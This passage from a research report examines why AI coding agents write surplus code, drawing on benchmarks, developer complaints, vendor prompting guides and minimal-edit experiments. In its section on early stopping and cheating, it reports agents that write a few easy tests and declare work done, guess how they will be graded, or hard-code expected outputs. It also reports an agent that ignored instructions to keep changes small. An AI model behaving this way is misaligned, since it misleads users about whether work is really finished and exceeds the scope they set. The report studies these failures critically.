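Cyclomatic complexity is the number of independent paths through a function, and functions that score above 10 count as highly complex. Suppose a program has a 16-line function with a complexity of 5 and a 100-line function with a complexity of 20. Their masses are 20 and 200, so the erosion is 200/220, or 91%. Verbosity is closer to code bloat than erosion is, because erosion depends on how the code is arranged and not on whether the task needed it.

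Verbosity increased during 75.5% of the runs, and erosion increased during 77%. Nearly all the growth in verbosity came from duplication, which rose by 96%, while the density of wasteful patterns barely changed. On one problem, the main function in Claude Opus 4.7's code grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight stages. The function handled seven command-line options with seven nearly identical pairs of branches instead of one shared function.

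Agents' programs averaged 44% verbosity and 68% erosion, compared with 19% and 34% for 473 open-source Python projects. The comparison somewhat favours the human projects because the researchers designed the patterns for detecting waste to catch what agents do, and these may miss waste that is more typical of people. Most of the agents' programs also did not fully work. The best agent passed every test at only 14.8% of the stages.

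Orlanski and colleagues report that agents' verbosity grew about seven times as fast as that of the human projects. However, they measured growth per stage for the agents and per sampled commit for the human projects. A stage adds a whole feature, while a commit may change only a few lines.

Eight models appear in both this study and Zhu and colleagues' test of single repairs. The excess edit distances below are for the versions with reasoning where Zhu and colleagues tested both:

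| Model | Excess edit distance, single repairs | Verbosity, repeated extension | Erosion, repeated extension |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.39 | 33% | 51% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.30 | 32% | 49% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.15 | 44% | 72% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.15 | 51% | 76% |
| GLM 5.1 | 0.10 | 41% | 71% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.09 | 44% | 75% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.07 | 48% | 76% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.06 | 44% | 75% |

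The two models that over-edited most in single repairs wrote the least verbose programs when they had to keep extending them. One possible reason is that an agent that rewrites existing functions can merge repeated logic instead of adding near-copies. But both models come from OpenAI and ran in OpenAI's agent software, so something else about the company's training or tools could explain the pattern. The other six models show no clear relation between the two measures. A model's score on small repairs therefore does not reliably predict how its programs will grow.

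Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench*, a public leaderboard for the same problems, covers several newer models:

| Model | Effort setting | Verbosity | Erosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Extra high | 38% | 66% |
| GPT-6 Sol | Medium | 39% | 79% |
| GPT-6 Sol | Extra high | 36% | 75% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Medium | 22% | 70% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Medium | 23% | 70% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Extra high | 16% | 56% |
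| Claude Opus 5.5 | Medium | 35% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Extra high | 24% | 50% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Extra high | 24% | 47% |

Verbosity has fallen considerably in the newest models. Programs written by GPT-6 Astra at its highest effort setting scored below the 19% average for human projects. Anthropic's models have improved on erosion, but every OpenAI model in the table scored worse on it than GPT-5.5. All three models with results at two effort settings wrote cleaner code at the higher one, though the difference was small for GPT-6 Sol. Opus 5.5 cost about four times as much per stage at the higher setting.

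Bloated code can still have a low verbosity score, because an unrequested feature raises the score only if its lines match a pattern or duplicate other code. The leaderboard also doesn't show which prompt each run used. Two of its three GPT-5.4 entries match runs in which Orlanski and colleagues asked for cleaner code or a written plan, so some of the newer runs may have used similar prompts. The leaderboard has no entries for Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2, Gemini 4 or Kimi K3.1.

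The evidence is less clear on how much the extra code hampers later work. *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) used chains of two pull requests to test how well an agent could build on code written by agents and by people. It concludes that agents' code creates maintenance problems that compound as others extend it. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* found that agents' success rate on later tasks was 5.6 percentage points lower on average when they built on their own earlier work. This was mainly because that work already failed some earlier tests, not because the code was harder to maintain. Bloat may matter more to human reviewers, whom neither experiment studied.

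### Complaints about unrequested code

Developers' own accounts cover everyday work that benchmarks leave out. They can show that a behaviour occurs but not how often, because people rarely post about a fix that went smoothly. They also cannot show which reward caused the behaviour, because users see only the finished model.

The most detailed complaint is *Agent behavior*, an undated post on Cursor's forum by someone using the company's agent on a production system. The user calls the model "Cursor 2,5 fast", which probably means Composer 2.5. When asked to add an amount to a summary text, the agent wrote more than 50 lines, including a new calculation function and a second loop over the same items, although the existing loop had already computed the totals. When asked to fix a form field that kept showing an old value, it wrote a new function of at least 15 lines, but the cause was a single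 check that treated empty text as missing.

According to the writer, the agent admitted its mistake each time, then repeated it on the next task. It also ignored standing instructions to keep changes small. The writer blames a preference for solutions that look complete and wants training to penalize writing a new function when a one-line fix would do. That diagnosis is plausible but untested. Composer also learns from users' responses, so test rewards are not the only possible cause.

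Several similar complaints appeared on the forum Hacker News on 22 April 2026, under a link titled *Over-editing refers to a model modifying code beyond what is necessary*. One commenter wrote that GPT-5.4 follows instructions precisely but that its reasoning leads it to do too much. Another had asked Codex, running GPT-5.4 at its highest effort setting, to prepare a website for translation. It followed the official guidelines well, but it also rewrote the layout and placeholder text of every page. A third said that agents wrap code throughout a project in error handlers that print the error and continue.

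The discussion linked to a blog post about the research that became Zhu and colleagues' paper, so it attracted people with opinions on over-editing, but those opinions differed. Some commenters said they had always tidied nearby code while working on something else and saw nothing wrong with an agent doing the same. Another said they had not noticed over-editing in Claude Code or Codex for quite a while.

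Surplus code can also start with the plan. In *AI can be a great help in doing the wrong thing well* (Monospace Mentor, 29 August 2026), Jochen Lillich describes building a small interactive website with an agent whose model he does not name. After connecting the site to the streaming service Twitch, the agent proposed a further task to make the connection more resilient. Lillich approved the proposal without understanding it.

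The first attempt took hours, and a separate agent judged the result too flawed to save. The second produced working code with tests, but it covered unlikely cases, such as Twitch issuing an access token that the site then failed to store. Lillich asked whether the code was worth maintaining and was told it wasn't, so a day's work was wasted.

A measure of over-editing could miss this kind of bloat because all of the code served the task as the agent had written it. None of these accounts is about a model from autumn 2026. The leaderboard is better evidence for those models.

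### Small changes and copied code

Other developers have the opposite complaint. In the Hacker News discussion, one commenter said that agents often leave existing code unchanged when adapting it to the new requirement would work much better. Another had tried telling agents which parts of a project they could change freely, with mixed success. The agents usually made a small change, even if that meant duplicating code or misusing an existing function.

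Orlanski gives examples in a blog post, *Coding Agents Are Lazy Patchers*, based on an earlier, 20-problem version of the benchmark. In one example, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a 65-line function to read numbers in a circuit description. At the next stage, the program also had to accept an "unknown" value, so the agent added a slightly altered copy of the function. Adding one parameter to the original would have saved more than 60 lines. The agent also duplicated the code that evaluates the circuit. Over eight stages, the program grew from 627 lines to 5,204, and the agent never merged the copies.

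GPT-5.2-Codex, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GLM-4.7 also copied code. Duplicates made up about 9% of the code from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the lowest share of the four, and nearly 25% of GLM-4.7's. But the models were "lazy" only in that they tended not to reorganize code. From one stage to the next, the lines GPT-5.1-Codex-Max changed could equal 80% of the program's size, and the figure for GLM-4.7 exceeded 110%.

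Copying a function instead of editing it also bloats code. Copying has an advantage under a test reward because code that depends on the original function keeps working, so the old tests still pass. An edit-aware reward that counts changed lines would not encourage copying, since a 75-line copy changes more lines than a small edit to the original. But a developer might encourage it by telling an agent to leave existing functions untouched.

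### Stopping after a few easy tests

Agents can also do too little. In *Early stopping and low-quality delivery in frontier coding agents*, Fu describes a pattern from training and evaluating large coding agents. An agent reasons about which tests the evaluation will probably run, writes a couple of easy ones, makes them pass and declares the task finished, leaving unusual inputs untested and the actual requirement unmet. Fu reports that the problem tends to worsen as models get larger and more capable, but gives no figures for how often it happens.

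Fu distinguishes this from reward hacking, because the agent does not alter the tests, insert the expected outputs or interfere with the scoring. As an example, Fu cites a Google DeepMind experiment in which an agent first wrote a test that checked only whether a function returned an empty list when given an empty list. The agent then wrote a function that always returned an empty list. The test was valid and the code passed it, but the function was useless for any other input.

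According to Fu, training teaches a model to guess how it will be graded and to do just enough to satisfy that guess. Fu describes a case from Cursor's review of agents' work on SWE-bench in which an agent couldn't reproduce a reported bug. The agent concluded that someone had already fixed the bug and that the task was probably a test, so it looked for the existing fix instead of writing one.

Some of the other evidence fits less well. Fu cites an OpenAI experiment in which reinforcement learning raised the rate at which a model mentioned being evaluated from 2% to 20.6% on alignment tests. The rate stayed at zero on capability tests, which are more like coding tasks. A model may guess that it is being evaluated without mentioning it, but it doesn't need to guess anything about the grader to stop early. If quick attempts often pass the training tests, a pass-or-fail reward gives an agent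 no reason to keep checking its work.

If Fu is right, the same habit could produce either too much code or too little, depending on whether the model predicts hidden tests of unusual inputs or a superficial check. Better tests would reduce early stopping, because incomplete programs would fail them, but they would do less to reduce surplus code.

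## What vendors say they have changed, and what instructions achieve

Anthropic and OpenAI have both acknowledged some of the behaviour that developers complain about, mostly in guides for people who build on their models. The guides mostly offer advice on prompting, rather than claims about training or measured results. In them, neither company attributes surplus code to test rewards or preference data, or gives figures for the size of edits.

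### Anthropic on over-engineering and scope

Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* is an undated guide that covers models up to Claude Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5. In a section on "overeagerness", Anthropic writes that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 tend to over-engineer by creating extra files, adding needless abstractions and building in flexibility that nobody requested. It suggests a prompt that limits the model to changes the user requested or that are clearly necessary. The prompt tells the model not to tidy the code around a bug fix, document code it did not change, handle errors that cannot happen or write helper functions for one-time operations.

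Yet Opus 4.6 had one of the lowest excess edit distances in Zhu and colleagues' test of single repairs. The difference is probably due to the tasks, since a model has much less opportunity to create files or abstractions when fixing one inserted bug in a ten-line function than when adding a new feature.

The section names only two older models, but later ones may behave similarly. Anthropic tells readers to treat advice about a named model as measured on that model, and to test it again before using it with another. *Prompting Claude Opus 5* says that this newer model can also expand a task, by adding steps nobody requested or by applying its own judgement about what the task should be. Anthropic suggests a prompt telling the model to do the work at its intended scope and, if it sees a better approach, to mention it in a sentence and carry on with the task as given.

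Opus 5 also writes longer answers, reports and other documents than earlier Opus models. Lowering its effort setting makes it think less but does not reliably shorten what the user sees. In multi-turn safety tests, Anthropic found the model's responses longer and more detailed than desirable. These remarks concern prose, so they are not evidence that Opus 5 writes longer programs.

Anthropic says its latest models are "trained for precise instruction following", which is the nearest thing to a claim about training. For example, it says a model asked to suggest changes will sometimes only suggest them, even if the user wanted the model to make them. It advises users to request any extra features they want. This training could reduce surplus code when the request is specific, but Anthropic does not say what kind of reward it used or whether edits became smaller.

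The guide also includes opposing prompts. One tells the model to implement changes by default and to infer the most useful action when the request is unclear. Another tells it to change nothing without a clear instruction. Two developers using the same model could therefore see quite different amounts of over-editing, depending on which prompt they copied.

### OpenAI on task boundaries and testing

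OpenAI says in *Using GPT-6*, also undated, that GPT-6 Astra excels at respecting task boundaries, but gives no measurement to support this. The low verbosity of Astra's programs on the SlopCode Bench leaderboard is consistent with the claim, but that score does not measure whether a model stays within its task.

OpenAI acknowledges that Astra's thorough testing before it finishes can be broader than small tasks require. The company suggests telling the model not to write tests for minor, reversible changes when the tests would only mirror the implementation, and to run further tests only when a new change, a failure or an unresolved concern justifies them.

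Unneeded test files are also code bloat, since someone has to review and maintain them. But the measures in the earlier experiments would mostly miss them. Gloaguen and colleagues do not count edits to tests as changes, and models in the repair experiments are asked only for the corrected program. A model could therefore appear to improve by moving surplus code from the program into the tests.

OpenAI says that Astra is also more likely than earlier models to ask for clarification, so it can stop when the user expects it to continue. The guide therefore offers prompts that tell the model to favour action and not to settle for a partial solution. These may help with long tasks, but a developer who uses them for every request could encourage the model to add extras that it would otherwise have asked about.

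In an older section of *Using GPT-6*, OpenAI says GPT-5.6 can be proactive and persistent on multi-step tasks. It suggests a policy that lets the model edit code within the scope of a request without asking, but requires confirmation for "a material expansion of scope". If the user asks only for a review or a diagnosis, the model should report its findings and change nothing.

OpenAI's guide to the previous model, *Using GPT-5.5*, advises developers to be explicit about code reuse, the tests they expect and what counts as finished. OpenAI warns that raising the reasoning effort can make results worse if the task lacks clear stopping criteria. The guide also has a text-editing prompt that asks the model to preserve the original's length and structure before improving its style. This prompt resembles the instruction Zhu and colleagues tested on code, but OpenAI recommends it for documents and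 messages.

The emphasis has moved from defining the finished result, to asking permission before expanding the task, to a claim that the model respects the task's limits. This may reflect real improvement, different problems in each model, or a change in what OpenAI's customers asked about.

### Cheating on tests is a different problem

Anthropic says in a separate section that Claude can focus too heavily on passing tests at the expense of a general solution. This concerns reward hacking, such as hard-coding the expected outputs. Reward hacking does not necessarily produce surplus code, because a program that returns hard-coded answers may be much shorter than one that computes them.

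Anthropic suggests prompting the model to write a solution that works on all valid inputs and to report faulty tests instead of working around them. It has given this advice across several generations of models, using almost the same wording in an earlier guide for people moving from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Claude 4.

The prompt against cheating could make bloat worse. It ends with a request for robust, maintainable and extendable code, while the prompt against over-engineering tells the model not to design for hypothetical future requirements. A developer who uses both prompts leaves the model to decide how flexible "extendable" code should be. Anthropic does not report testing the two together.

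Rewarding models for passing tests could plausibly encourage both cheating and longer code, but a vendor can admit that its models sometimes cheat on tests without admitting that training on tests made their code longer.

### The instructions built into coding agents

A coding agent's behavior also depends on its system prompt, the standing instructions that the vendor places before the user's request. *Codex CLI vs Claude Code on autonomy*, a February 2026 blog post by the software company nilenso, compares the prompts in OpenAI's Codex CLI and Anthropic's Claude Code. OpenAI's prompt tells the model to be ambitious and creative when the user is starting something new. It permits worthwhile extras without "gold-plating" when the request is vague, and asks for "surgical and targeted" work when the scope is tight. nilenso describes Claude Code's prompt as focused mainly on restraint.

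System prompts change between releases. Anthropic removed more than 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for models such as Opus 5 and Fable 5, according to *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) by Anthropic employee Thariq Shihipar. The old prompt told the model to write no comments by default, to keep any comment to one short line and to create no planning documents unless the user asked for them. The new prompt tells it to match the surrounding code's comments, naming and style.

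Shihipar explains that older models often wrote incorrect comments, so Anthropic accepted a rule that was too strict for some projects. The rule also clashed with other instructions. In records of its own staff using Claude Code, Anthropic found single requests that contained instructions both to document the code as appropriate and to add no comments. OpenAI advised GPT-5.1 users to look for conflicting instructions when the model misbehaved.

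Anthropic says that the shorter prompt caused no measurable loss on its coding evaluations, but it does not say whether those evaluations measured the amount of code. If they checked only whether programs worked, they would not have detected an increase in comments or helper functions.

OpenAI reports a similar change. In a sample of its internal tests, coding agents with leaner system prompts scored roughly 10–15% higher, used 41–66% fewer tokens and cost 33–67% less. OpenAI advises treating these ranges as a rough guide. The agents may also have used fewer tokens without writing smaller patches.

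### One clause about the original code

Independent researchers have measured how instructions affect edits. Zhu and colleagues gave each model a description of what a function should do, followed by the broken function. The ordinary prompt ended with "Fix and complete my function", and the other version added "but keep as much of the original code as possible". The prompts were otherwise identical, and both told the model not to change the function's signature or documentation.

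Across the 50 configurations, the clause cut the average excess edit distance by about a third, from 0.195 to 0.131. In a 100-token function, that is roughly a drop from 25 surplus tokens to 15. Added cognitive complexity fell by 27%. Edits became smaller in every configuration, and the pass rate rose in 40 of the 50, by 2.3 percentage points on average. This higher pass rate persisted when the researchers sampled repeated answers and when they reworded the prompts.

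The models that over-edited most benefited most from the clause. With reasoning on, GPT-5.5's excess fell from 0.299 to 0.159, while Claude Opus 4.7's barely changed. Even so, GPT-5.5 with the clause still had about twice the excess that Opus 4.7 had without it. Among smaller open-weight models, the average excess fell from 0.176 to 0.121 and the pass rate rose from 79% to 83%.

Zhu and colleagues conclude that over-editing is a default behaviour rather than a limit on what the models can do. The rise in pass rates supports this, because the models evidently could find the small repairs. However, the wording of the ordinary request may exaggerate the default. The request is to "complete" a function that is already complete apart from the bug, which could suggest that something is missing. A developer who asked for a bug fix might see less over-editing without the clause, and less improvement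 from adding it.

### Permission to leave correct code alone

Zhan and colleagues tested a different instruction on their 1,512 correct programs. In their standard prompt, they told the model to fix the bugs, although there were none. In the alternative, they told it to check for bugs first and return the code unchanged if there were none, and they labelled the program "Code" instead of "Buggy code".

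In the table, "edit-aware" refers to training with PreciseCoder. Each cell gives the result under the standard prompt and then under the alternative:

| Model | Training | No-change rate | Correct programs broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | None | 30.6% → 68.3% | 19.3% → 11.5% |
| 4 billion | Tests alone | 19.3% → 51.4% | 17.8% → 10.9% |
| 4 billion | Edit-aware | 48.0% → 71.9% | 13.5% → 7.6% |
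| 9 billion | None | 36.6% → 71.0% | 18.7% → 9.6% |
| 9 billion | Tests alone | 30.7% → 51.5% | 11.4% → 10.1% |
| 9 billion | Edit-aware | 51.6% → 73.7% | 11.8% → 7.4% |
| 27 billion | None | 31.1% → 75.5% | 15.5% → 7.1% |
| 27 billion | Tests alone | 26.9% → 67.9% | 12.6% → 7.3% |
| 27 billion | Edit-aware | 45.8% → 80.4% | 11.1% → 5.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Vendor's own | 39.7% → 74.0% | 21.5% → 10.0% |
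| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | Vendor's own | 22.1% → 48.7% | 17.9% → 14.6% |

When the prompt gave models permission to leave correct programs alone, the share they left unchanged rose by 14 to 44 percentage points, including among models trained with Ke and colleagues' edit-aware reward. The instruction had a larger effect on these programs than the reward did. With permission, the 4-billion-parameter model without edit-aware training left 68% of them unchanged, compared with 48% for the edit-aware model under the standard prompt. The new prompt also reduced the edit-aware models' lead over models without that training from about 15–17 points to 3–5.

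The harm from training on tests alone, however, was larger under the alternative prompt. That training lowered the no-change rate by 11, 6 and 4 points for the three model sizes under the standard prompt, and by 17, 20 and 8 points under the alternative. Test-based training thus seems to have made these models less likely to conclude that no change was needed, even when the prompt explicitly allowed it. These are single runs, but the gap widened at all three sizes.

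Models whose training included correct programs gained least from the new prompt, presumably because they had already learned that a program described as buggy might be correct. The 4-billion-parameter model's no-change rate rose from about 74% to 83%, and the 9-billion-parameter model's rose from about 72% to 78%.

Part of the improvement must come from removing the false statement that the code had bugs. The new prompt also added an explicit first step, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of allowing the model to leave code alone from the effect of telling it to investigate first. The experiment tested only correct programs, and a prompt that makes a model more willing to leave code alone might also make it overlook real bugs. This risk is real, because Gloaguen and colleagues found that agents often left broken code unchanged when a recent patch appeared to have fixed it.

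### Where instructions fall short

Zhan and colleagues told GPT-5.6 Sol to make minimal edits to programs with one-line bugs, and not to write a new solution, reformat correct lines or change comments. Its edit precision was still only 61.5%. The model therefore produced much of the surplus code in that test despite strict instructions.

A model can also mention an instruction less often yet follow it better. Before edit-aware training, the researchers' own 9-billion-parameter model referred to minimal edits about 5.3 times per 1,000 words of reasoning. After training, the rate fell to 3.0, but its edits were much smaller.

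Asking for small changes may also work less well when the task needs a substantial one. Zhong and colleagues found that, on their Rust pull requests, a system prompt asking for the smallest possible edit did not consistently make edits smaller or more successful. They give this as a reason for training Olmo3 7B with an edit-aware reward instead. In Zhu and colleagues' test, restoring one or two details is always enough, so keeping the original code is nearly always good advice. In a pull request, the model has to work out which parts of the original must change, and an instruction to change little does not help with that.

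Weaker models may also follow such instructions less reliably, but capability cannot be the whole explanation, because the clause about the original code helped many small models. The two studies differed in prompt wording, programming language and kind of task. Testing both prompts on both sets of tasks would show which of these differences mattered.

Long sessions are another difficulty for such instructions. The agent in the Cursor forum complaint did not follow standing instructions to keep changes small. The experiments on short functions put the instruction right next to the code, whereas an agent on a real project may have read thousands of lines since the instruction last appeared.

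### A new prompt or a new model

When a coding agent starts making smaller edits after an update, the vendor may have changed the model's training, the system prompt or both, and users can't tell which from the finished product alone. The clause about the original code reduced GPT-5.5's excess edit distance by 0.14 without any change to the model. In the same researchers' test, the excess fell by about as much, 0.13, from Claude Sonnet 3.5 to Sonnet 4.

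The same applies when a product seems to get worse. If Claude Code now writes more comments than it did in early 2026, one possible cause is that Anthropic deleted the rule against them. An increase with that cause would not be evidence about the rewards used to train Opus 5 or Fable 5.

Zhu and colleagues avoid much of this problem by sending the same short prompts to each model through the vendors' APIs. Differences between versions in their test are therefore better evidence about the models themselves than developers' impressions of Codex or Claude Code. However, these differences do not show which part of the training changed.

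The success of an instruction also does not show which kind of training produced the habit, since a prompt might suppress it in either case. Vendors could separate the effect of a new model from that of a new system prompt by running the old and new models under both the old and new prompts, and publishing the size of the edits as well as the pass rate. If edits shrank only under the new prompt, the reduction would be due to the new instructions rather than a change in the model's habits.
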